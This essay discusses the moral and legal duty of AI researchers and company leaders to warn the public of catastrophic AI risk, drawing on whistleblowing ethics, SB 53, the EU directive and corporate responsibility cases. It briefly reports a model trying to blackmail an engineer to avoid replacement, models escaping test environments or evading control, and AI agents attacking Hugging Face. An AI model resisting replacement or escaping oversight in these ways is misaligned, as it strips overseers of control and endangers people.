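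Richard De George, whose five conditions set a high bar for a duty to blow the whistle, argued in a 1981 article on the case that the engineers did not have to go public. Engineers can say how safe a car is and what a safer one would cost, but deciding whether the extra safety is worth the money is not an engineering question, and large companies leave it to managers. An engineer who clearly reports a danger to those managers has done her job. She doesn't have to insist that they accept her view, which may be wrong, since equally competent colleagues often disagree about whether a design is safe enough. He added that people who go public risk their careers, and that morality does not require engineers to be heroes. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, call his article a classic and ask whether its analysis still holds for people who design autonomous machines.

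Kenneth Alpern replied in 1983 that engineers already have demanding duties under ordinary morality. Everyone should take due care not to contribute to serious harm. That means finding out what harm your actions may do, taking precautions, and being ready to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. People must take more care when they could contribute to greater harm or play a more critical part in it. Alpern also rejected the excuse that managers make the decisions. A manager can't sell a design that no engineer has drawn up and submitted, so the Pinto's engineers had some control even without authority.

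Alpern is right about the managers. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, observes that "the organization" gives engineers a convenient way to avoid responsibility, much as fate or the gods do for other people. De George's own premise also counts against him. If engineering can't settle how much risk is acceptable, the people who will ride in the car have at least as strong a claim to a say in the decision as Ford's managers, and they can't have that say if nobody tells them about the tank.

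But Alpern's argument supports a duty to refuse to take part more strongly than a duty to call a newspaper. McFarland's *Occidental Engineering Case Study* describes an engineer named Wayne whose manager wants him to certify defective software despite his objections. Wayne can certify it, refuse, or actively oppose it. If he certifies software he believes is defective, he helps deceive whoever relies on the certificate, so he should refuse even if his manager fires him. If she then gets somebody else to sign, whether Wayne must keep opposing her depends partly on what he would lose by doing so. De George was right that there is a limit to how much an engineer must give up, but wrong to think that reporting to management normally satisfies the duty.

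De George and Alpern both hoped institutions would make such sacrifices rarer. De George wanted companies and governments to ensure that safety did not depend on heroes. Alpern looked to regulation, legal remedies and professional societies willing to censure, boycott or strike.

### What warning has cost

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what happens to people who speak up. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each one, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

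Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the ranges reflect missing information). Employers unfairly dismissed six to nine of them, and at least four received death threats. Speaking up damaged 13 to 17 careers and helped five to nine. Erin Brockovich, one of those who did well, received $2.5 million after exposing an American utility company.

At least 26 of the 30 seem to have had a moral motive, though at least ten had a grudge, either as well or instead, and eight had a financial motive. Mixed motives don't affect whether people needed the warning, just as a tenant who dislikes his landlord should still report a gas leak. At least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said, and at least 13 feared retaliation. Worry about damaging the organisation deterred only two, so loyalty to an employer may deter people less in practice than philosophers suggest.

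These figures don't give the odds for an AI researcher who speaks up today. Beri and Baker's lists contain only famous cases in which the warning was heard. They leave out the engineer whose manager thanked her and fixed the fault, and the engineer whose employer silenced her before anyone heard of her, so the true rate of retaliation could be higher or lower. A fifth of the cases come from intelligence agencies, where a leaker may go to prison. Beri and Baker also point out that AI is a small, close-knit industry, which could make the social consequences of speaking up unusually severe.

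The financial cost can be large. *The New York Times* reported that Kokotajlo risked losing vested shares worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He kept the shares, but when he refused he had no assurance that he would.

Employees who stay also have a lot in shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, cite self-reported data in which the median Anthropic engineer earned about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. That is between

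0.44 × $557,000 ≈ $245,000 and 0.57 × $557,000 ≈ $317,000

in shares for each year of work, and someone who loses her job will usually lose whatever has not yet vested.

### Three laws against retaliation

Legal protection reduces what researchers risk by warning, so it can extend the duty to warn. Three measures matter most to AI staff. The first is California's SB 53. FindLaw and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduce its rules on employees. The second is the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, it explicitly covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026. The third, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is only a bill. In June 2026 two of its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

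| | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom | Protection for going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | None |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The organisation or public authorities | Under certain conditions |
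| US bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | None |

SB 53 protects the evaluator in the invented case if she takes her result to the attorney general. Her job is to assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include a model evading its developer's control. She must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the company then fires her, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and a court can order temporary relief while the case continues.

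The pretraining researcher is probably outside that group, although LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the boundary ambiguous. Like any other employee, she is still protected if she reports a breach of SB 53 itself. The law forbids some false or misleading statements, so she might have a breach to report if the company published a reassuring account of the model. The contractor has less protection because amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a critic said the final text had been "winnowed down to only certain people".

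Of the three measures, only the European directive protects people who go public. Its article on *Public Disclosures* covers someone who has reported to the authorities if they have not taken appropriate action in time, normally three months. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. An AI catastrophe would qualify. But she has to be reporting a breach of EU law, so the directive does not help a researcher in Paris who says only that superintelligence may kill everyone. Koivula and Koch add that countries have adopted these rules differently, and that it is unclear whether the directive covers dangers from models that companies use only internally.

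People outside the EU can also report to its AI Office, though AIWI notes that the directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts. A report may now achieve more because, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has had formal powers since August to investigate and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI.

Gitau and colleagues support the American bill but find gaps in it. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could point to a token response and argue that the employee had no protection. It leaves out staff of independent testing organisations if the AI company does not pay them. It also does not protect an employee who goes public after every official route has failed. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect employees who go public in that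 case, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

These laws make it much harder for the evaluator to justify keeping her result from the authorities. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, and it protects her if she goes to the attorney general instead. Even a duty of easy rescue that demands little sacrifice might now require her to make one of these reports. The laws do far less to support a public warning in the United States. If the attorney general quietly stops the release, he protects people without warning them. If he does nothing, she must decide whether to go public without SB 53's protection.

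Legal protection also doesn't remove every sacrifice involved in warning. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody could prove that OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026 was retaliation. A court may award the evaluator back pay years later, but she needs something to live on until then, and the court can't restore her relationships with former colleagues.

### Seven acts, from cheap to costly

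A researcher who fears a catastrophe can do several things, which usually cost more the further down this list they come:

1. *Not misleading people.* She doesn't tell anyone that her work is safe if she believes it isn't. This rarely costs anything.
2. *Answering honestly when asked.* She may have an awkward dinner with her parents, or an awkward talk with the press office.
3. *Refusing silencing terms.* This is cheap for a recruit who has other offers. It can cost a fortune on the way out, as Kokotajlo found.
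4. *Joining a collective statement.* Her managers may be annoyed, but she has company.
5. *Speaking alone, by name.* She may lose a promotion or her place in important meetings, and perhaps her job.
6. *Resigning and saying why.* She gives up her salary and unvested shares.
7. *Disclosing confidential facts.* She risks her job, a lawsuit and a reputation that frightens other employers.

This order does not always hold. An anonymous report to a regulator may require less sacrifice than a signed article, even though it discloses confidential facts. Refusing to mislead can also require a large sacrifice. If the company orders the evaluator to sign a safety report containing the false claim that her test found nothing, she must refuse, even though it may fire her. Signing would deceive the people in danger, and the limit on how much she must sacrifice to help them does not permit her to do that.

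Kokotajlo probably did more than duty required when he refused to sign the exit agreement. Few people think a person must risk most of his family's savings just to stay free to speak later, and he could not count on his refusal changing anyone else's terms. A recruit with a rival offer has no comparable excuse for agreeing to a similar restriction, because she can ask the company to remove it before she accepts.

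### The pretraining researcher

The first case is a pretraining researcher who has seen no secret test but shares Coxon's general fear. The duty of easy rescue requires her at most to sign a collective statement, and only if enough colleagues sign to keep the risk small. But she is helping to create the danger, so she should also say in her own name that she fears what she is building, even if she loses a promotion for it. Colleagues have already said much the same in public, though, and the less her own statement would add, the less she is obliged to sacrifice to make it.

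Fear alone doesn't oblige a researcher to resign to warn people, although resigning can make a warning more powerful. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Coxon's exit was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill that three senators were negotiating. But Coxon could not have foreseen that response, and most resignations don't get a similar one.

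Profit can strengthen a researcher's duty to warn by weakening her excuses for staying silent. If she has $10 million in vested shares, losing her salary will not threaten her livelihood, so she can hardly say that speaking out alone is too great a sacrifice. Her job title adds little to her duty, and the public's right to know also adds little when she has no hidden facts to disclose.

Now suppose a colleague tells the pretraining researcher about the test result. Knowing it changes which acts would do any good, though not how much she must be willing to sacrifice. Signing a general letter about AI risk wouldn't tell the public about this hazard. She should first find out whether the evaluator will report the result, and offer the evaluator her support. If the evaluator won't report it, she must take it to someone who can stop the release. Because she helped build the model, she must accept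 some damage to her career to do this. If that fails, she should tell the public that the hazard exists, unless she would probably lose her livelihood by doing so. She may reach that limit sooner than the evaluator would, because SB 53 gives her weaker protection.

### The evaluator

The evaluator's role requires her to give up more than any other basis for a duty to warn does. She can't justify keeping quiet to save her job, because her job is to find hazards like this one and she would be failing to do it.

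So she must be willing to lose her position and her unvested shares to reveal this hazard. She should go first to the board and then to the attorney general, if there is time before the release. If neither acts, she should say publicly that the model has a grave undisclosed hazard, without describing the method. Her own part in hiding the result strengthens the case, though it wouldn't by itself require her to lose her job.

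Her duty has a limit too. Taking a job that may end badly doesn't commit her to accepting bankruptcy or prison. If the company could sue her for more than she will ever earn, or if no employer would hire her again, she may have a good excuse for telling the authorities but not the public. Under Singer's strong principle, neither she nor the contractor would have this excuse. Her role doesn't cover general fears about superintelligence, so she need give up no more to warn about those than a colleague in pretraining would.

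### Visas, savings and seniority

Imagine two pretraining researchers who did the same work on the same model and believe the same things about it. One is an American citizen with $5 million in the bank. The other joined in the spring, sends money to her parents in Chennai, and is in the United States on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the company fires them, the first can take a year off, but the second may have to leave the country and lose years of progress towards permanent residence.

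Both researchers have the same ground for a duty, and we can put the same cap on what each must sacrifice, but the second reaches that cap much sooner. She need not speak alone and by name if doing so would put her job at serious risk, while the first probably must. She is not excused from every kind of speaking up because she is on a visa, since both researchers can refuse to mislead people and can use an anonymous channel if they have something to report.

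The cap should therefore depend on what a loss would do to someone's life, not on a fixed dollar amount, because a $20,000 fine that would merely inconvenience one of these researchers would be disastrous for the other.

Congress could reduce the difference. Gitau and colleagues propose letting an employee whose immigration status is at risk because of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint is pending. The current bill has no immigration provisions. If it included this protection, the second researcher could safely do more and would therefore have a greater duty to warn.

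Seniority makes warning riskier in some ways and safer in others. A senior researcher often has more unvested equity to lose, and Gitau and colleagues worry that the bill's failure to address equity will deter the people best able to spot a problem. But she usually has more savings too, and journalists are more likely to return her calls. Hubinger's case suggests that she may also be safer than a junior critic. Senior staff should therefore be the first to give a general warning. The order matters less for a specific hazard, because a first-year engineer may be the only person who noticed it.

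### Warning together

Suppose a company would dismiss at most five people over a public letter, because it needs the rest. If it picks them at random from *n* signatories, each has a 5/*n* chance of losing her job. That is one in two with ten signatories and one in 200 with a thousand, so a letter that would take courage to sign in a group of ten takes very little in a group of a thousand.

The first person to sign a warning risks standing alone. A group can avoid this with a conditional pledge, in which a trusted outsider collects names and publishes them only when there are, say, 300. A researcher then can't give the fear of standing alone as her reason for refusing. A non-profit called Psst already does something similar for information. According to Koivula and Koch, people can leave an encrypted account of a concern in its digital "safe" and ask Psst to contact them only if others raise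 similar concerns.

Colleagues can also share the losses. If a hundred people sign, the company dismisses five, and each of the five loses $400,000, the total is $2 million. Divided among all the signatories, it comes to

5 × $400,000 / 100 = $20,000

each. Five people would otherwise have suffered a loss that morality may not require of them, and now a hundred suffer one that most AI researchers could afford. AIWI offers grants for the defence of AI whistleblowers, but staff could also set up a fund of their own before anyone needs it.

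Large groups tend to agree on mild wording. Many of the people who signed July's letter on pacing AI development would not have signed one that said "we may be helping to kill you." So a researcher who signs a mild letter may not have said what she believes, and she may still have to say it when someone asks. A thousand signers also can't vouch for a test result that only four of them have seen.

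Researchers who did not see the problem themselves can support the person who did. They can confirm publicly that she held the job she says she held, and refuse to help managers build a case against her. The EU directive's protection against retaliation also covers colleagues who assist a whistleblower. A researcher on a precarious visa may not be able to do even this much in public, but a wealthy colleague who would rather not sign anything could pay the whistleblower's legal bills, which might let her afford to warn the public.

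## Do the leaders of AI companies owe more?

The chief executive in the invented case could protect the public by cancelling the release he approved, without telling anyone outside the company. The pretraining researcher who helped train the same model doesn't have that power. If Alpern is right that people must take more care when their part in a harm is more critical, the person who decides whether to take the risk owes more than someone who only makes it possible.

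He differs from her in other relevant ways. She learned of the test result from a colleague, whereas he can ask any department for any result and expect an answer that day. People rely on him much as they rely on the evaluator. If he tells a senator that the company puts safety first, the senator may drop a bill as a result. If he founded the company, his gains can also be hundreds of times an average employee's.

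Speaking out would also hurt a founder less than a researcher. The researcher might lose her job and her visa. A founder worth $20 billion who halved his fortune with one interview would still have $10 billion. So he may have a duty to give a warning that would be too great a sacrifice to require of her.

### Many hands

When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 paper *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thousands of people work on a frontier model, so a chief executive might likewise say that nobody, himself included, has much to answer for. Thompson thought we should ask what each person caused and whether he or she acted freely and knowingly, rather than put the responsibility on whoever is at the top or on the organisation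 as a whole, as the usual responses do.

On this view, a leader does not owe more just because of his title. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) is wary of the ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" for a disaster. In politics, at least, the leader usually suffers little for it, and the search for whoever made the mistakes often stops once he has done so.

But Thompson also thinks large organisations make it too easy to excuse individuals. In April 2010 a BP drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the damage, but it is easier to find out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. An executive can't plead ignorance just because he did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular step, since some kinds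 of fault are so common that any competent manager should expect them and guard against them. The head of an AI company may not know which test result will go missing, but he should know that people are slow to pass on bad news when they have a launch date to meet and own a lot of shares.

The leader does not become less responsible when more people share the work, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided. If the company hired another thousand researchers, he could still cancel the release just as easily. His responsibility might even grow, since each of the others would see less of the whole. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, makes a related point against theories that ask all members of an organisation to answer for its conduct. He argues that members of a hierarchy differ in their responsibility for wrongdoing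 because they differ in their power to counteract it.

Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. Even after everyone has been blamed for their own mistakes, the harm may be far greater than those mistakes seem to account for. Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. An AI catastrophe might be like that. Thompson proposes appointing people to oversee the design of an organisation, so that we know whom to blame if its defects are neglected. He observes that the people who knew about a defect often had no power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known, though often they should have. The evaluator and the chief executive could easily end up in those positions, because he, unlike her, can redesign the company so that her results reach the board.

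### Mice in the warehouse

Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. John Park was president of Acme Markets, an American grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found mice in a Baltimore warehouse. When they returned in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated.

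Acme pleaded guilty to breaking the food safety law. Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). It held that the law required executives with the relevant authority to look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. The Court admitted that this was demanding but called it "no more stringent than the public has a right to expect" of people who choose to run businesses that affect public health. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

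To convict Park, the government had to show not just that he held the top job, but that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to use it. An executive could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to act. The Court accepted that nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, but that didn't mean Park couldn't keep mice out of 16 warehouses. The chief executive of a frontier AI company can't follow every experiment either, but he can read the safety findings on the few leading models the company releases in a year.

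The letter about Philadelphia also counted against Park because it gave him notice that his system of delegation was failing. Many of the same people handled sanitation in both cities. Similarly, a chief executive whose models have already escaped a test environment can't claim to trust the system that let them out.

Justice Stewart dissented. He agreed that executives owed a duty of care to the public, but thought the trial judge had told the jury little more than to convict Park if it found him responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant. His complaint also applies to moral claims about leaders, because calling a chief executive ultimately responsible is empty until somebody says what he should have done.

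In *Park*, the court enforced a duty under a criminal food law to prevent a danger, not to announce it. The case therefore can't show that AI executives have a legal duty to warn anyone. But it shows that a court can hold a leader responsible for a failure that involved many other people.

### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers.

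They rated responsibility from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Saeri and colleagues defined it by three things:

- *Obligation* is how far someone "should proactively lead or initiate efforts to address the risk".
- *Capability* is how far someone has the specialised skills and resources to address it.
- *Causal influence* is how far someone causes or contributes to the resulting harm.

The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and they gave governments, regulators and standards bodies ratings in the same range. They assigned users at most moderate responsibility. They gave members of the public affected by AI they don't use ratings of 2 to 3 for most risks, although they considered both this group and users highly or extremely vulnerable.

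The ratings fit the view that people who control a danger owe more than those who merely face it. But the experts gave a single score for all three elements, so we can't tell whether they rated developers highly for causing the risks or for being able to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data won't settle. And because the experts rated seven types of actor rather than individual people, a score of 5 for developers doesn't show how to divide responsibility between a chief executive and a pretraining researcher. Thompson's approach of looking at what each of them controlled can help with that.

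### What leaders have told the public

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. By signing, they told the public that they took the risk of extinction seriously, but the statement did not include how likely they thought extinction was or that they were building the technology.

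In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that the producers of AI "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He was talking about jobs, and thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. But it would be odd if this duty covered unemployment and not the risk of AI killing people. Axios added that other leading AI executives had privately expressed the same concern about jobs. If Amodei is right about the duty, they owed it to the public to say what they had told the reporters.

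In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that he hoped would "jolt people awake". According to the passages in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that month, he feared a biological attack that might kill millions, and he listed AI companies among the dangers. He called the money a "trap" because the prospect of trillions of dollars a year makes it very hard to restrain AI at all. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such worries "made up".

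### Is it advertising?

Many critics don't believe these warnings, or don't think they are meant for the public's benefit. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction can also advertise how powerful the technology is. Seymour (2026), in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, goes further. He thinks that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment, and that the fantasy distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls the warnings "criti-hype" and complains that they come with round numbers and hardly any evidence.

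In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He also points out that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and thinks that frightening people would be a very stupid way to promote a product.

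The point about timing is convincing. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no product to advertise. That year he also said that AI would most likely end the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime, so he could evidently fear AI and promote it at the same time.

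A warning from the leader of an AI company can be sincere and still help sell the product. A roofer who tells you that your roof is about to fall in may be looking for work, but the roof is still worth checking. A warning is useful to the public if people can learn something from it that they couldn't have learned from an advertisement. Both will present the product as extraordinarily powerful, but only someone giving a warning has a reason to add that the company doesn't know how to control it, and to support this with examples of the company's own failures that outsiders can check. Leaders who give warnings should also say how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much their own company adds to the danger, and they should tell investors and customers the same thing they tell reporters.

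A sincere speaker will also ask for measures that would hurt him, so the remedies Amodei proposes are a good place to look for sincerity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers the essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. But a rule can burden one company much more than another. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's view that governments should start by requiring every frontier company to be transparent. Anthropic already publishes a good deal about its models, so that rule would demand more of secretive rivals. Amodei gave better evidence of sincerity in 2025, when he suggested giving the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models and said this was "obviously" not in his economic interest.

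By these standards, the 2023 statement fails almost completely as a warning, although its signatories may have meant every word. Amodei's later statements do much better. In September 2025 he put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%. Anthropic also disclosed that in a test Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, which was unlikely to help sell it as an office assistant. Yet Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage praising the same model. A leader could add the most information by saying what would make him halt a project, such as a particular test result, because people could then hold him to it.

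### What he owes shareholders

A chief executive also works for the company's owners, and a frank warning might lower the value of their shares. This gives him a reason not to alarm people carelessly, but it doesn't entitle him to hide a grave danger. A trustee who manages a block of flats for an orphan should get a good rent for her, but not by keeping quiet about a lift that is about to fall. In this case the shareholders would die along with everyone else, and they can't authorise him to endanger strangers for their benefit anyway.

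The law gives the leaders of some AI companies more freedom to warn the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm, according to the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public benefit it has promised to pursue, so they could defend a warning that reduced profits. But the public can't sue directors who strike that balance badly, so the law does little to enforce candour.

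Securities law can force leaders to disclose their company's risks. A prospectus has to cover them, and executives may not mislead investors with half-truths. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The same law can also make leaders cautious, because it restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering. Nervous lawyers may advise executives to avoid interviews altogether.

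A filing like Anthropic's is better than silence, since anyone can read it. But lawyers write the risk warnings in such filings partly to protect the company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, and they tend to include every risk they can think of. A reader can't tell from the mention of catastrophe whether the executives think about it every day or merely approved the wording. A leader who believes in the danger still has to tell people so somewhere they might look.

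### When a lawsuit quotes the warning

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

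The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the leaders have said. It quotes Altman on the end of the world, Amodei's 25%, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, on "summoning the demon". It adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong". Critics such as Jones dismiss the warnings as publicity, but these plaintiffs believe them and want a court to act on them.

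An executive reading the complaint might decide to say less in future. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave the plaintiffs little more than a remark about "many important concerns", which is much less useful to them than Altman's 2015 comments. If leaders respond to suits like this by speaking as vaguely as Zuckerberg, the public will learn less about the danger.

Still, Meta was named in the suit despite its bland statements. The complaint begins with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, not with anything an executive said. Reassuring people also carries legal risks. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of deceiving people by marketing ChatGPT as safe. A leader who fears both kinds of suit would be wise to say what he believes and be able to support it.

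Legislators could make it legally safer for leaders to speak candidly. American courts generally don't let an injured visitor prove negligence by showing that the owner repaired the stairs after the accident, because allowing this might discourage owners from making repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a leader's warning against him, but it would also keep judges from hearing some of the best evidence of what he knew. It might be wiser to protect only detailed reports to a regulator, because companies have more reason to withhold those than general statements of fear.

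The threat of a lawsuit is a poor moral excuse for a billionaire to stay silent, and most of the burden would fall on his company. If his words would help persuade a judge that the work is dangerous enough to halt, the people in danger have even more reason to hear them.

### Announcing a danger you could stop

If Park had put up a sign in every Acme shop warning that mice had got into the flour, he would have been honest with his customers, but his warehouse would still have been filthy. The customers could at least have bought their flour elsewhere, but nobody can escape a catastrophe that kills everyone by switching to another company.

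An ordinary researcher may be able to do no more than warn people. The chief executive in the hypothetical case can stop the release, and he must do so until the company has fixed the model. Telling the public about the shutdown problem and releasing the model anyway would be more honest than hiding the problem, but it would leave people in the same danger. After stopping the release, he should still disclose what happened, since a rival's model may have the same fault.

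The general danger from a race to superintelligence is different, because no single company can remove it. Amodei told Axios that "you can't just step in front of the train and stop it", and that the only thing to do was steer it. But he runs one of the companies in the race. He can slow his own company down, though he doesn't know whether that would help.

Even a small effect could matter enormously. Suppose that pausing one company's most advanced work lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in a thousand. In expectation it would save

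8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 lives,

whereas the replaceable researcher's resignation saved 0.8 on the figures used earlier. These numbers are invented too, and the pause might do harm if a more reckless company took the lead. But a leader who says that his stopping would make no difference is making a claim about eight million lives, and he should be able to show his reasoning.

A leader can also try to get the other companies to slow down with him, but this carries its own legal risk. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. The companies also face a suit for carrying on. A law that required all of them to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, and American antitrust law generally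 allows competitors to lobby for one together. When a leader's warning helps bring about such a law, it is part of stopping the danger rather than a substitute for stopping it.

### The case for asking less of leaders

A chief executive has less freedom than his title suggests. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit. Investors may want to replace a chief executive who slows down with someone who won't. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without warning in November 2023. His dismissal had nothing to do with warning the public, and he was back within days, but it showed how quickly a leader can lose control. A bold gesture could leave everyone worse off if it led to a chief executive's replacement by someone less careful.

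It may also be wrong to expect company leaders to decide how much risk the world should run. One of the Delphi experts thought governments had even more responsibility than private companies, because protecting the public ultimately falls to them. On this view, a leader who informs the government and obeys its rules has met his duty, and he shouldn't have to ruin his company because legislators heard the same warnings and chose not to act.

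A leader's words can also do more damage than a researcher's. A rival government is more likely to speed up its own programme because of something a leader said than because of a post like Coxon's, so leaders have good reason to speak less often and more carefully. A leader who has already warned people clearly and often has no duty to repeat the warning at every conference.

These arguments have some force, especially against the demand that one company stop alone. They are a much weaker excuse for a leader who keeps the public uninformed. The government can't take over responsibility for a hazard it hasn't heard about. The danger of careless words is a reason to speak accurately, and a leader has more help with that than anyone else at the company. Voters and legislators also need to know about the pressure from competitors. A chief executive who would rather slow down but thinks he can't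 should tell them which work he would halt if his rivals did the same, and what he has seen in his own models that makes him want to halt it.
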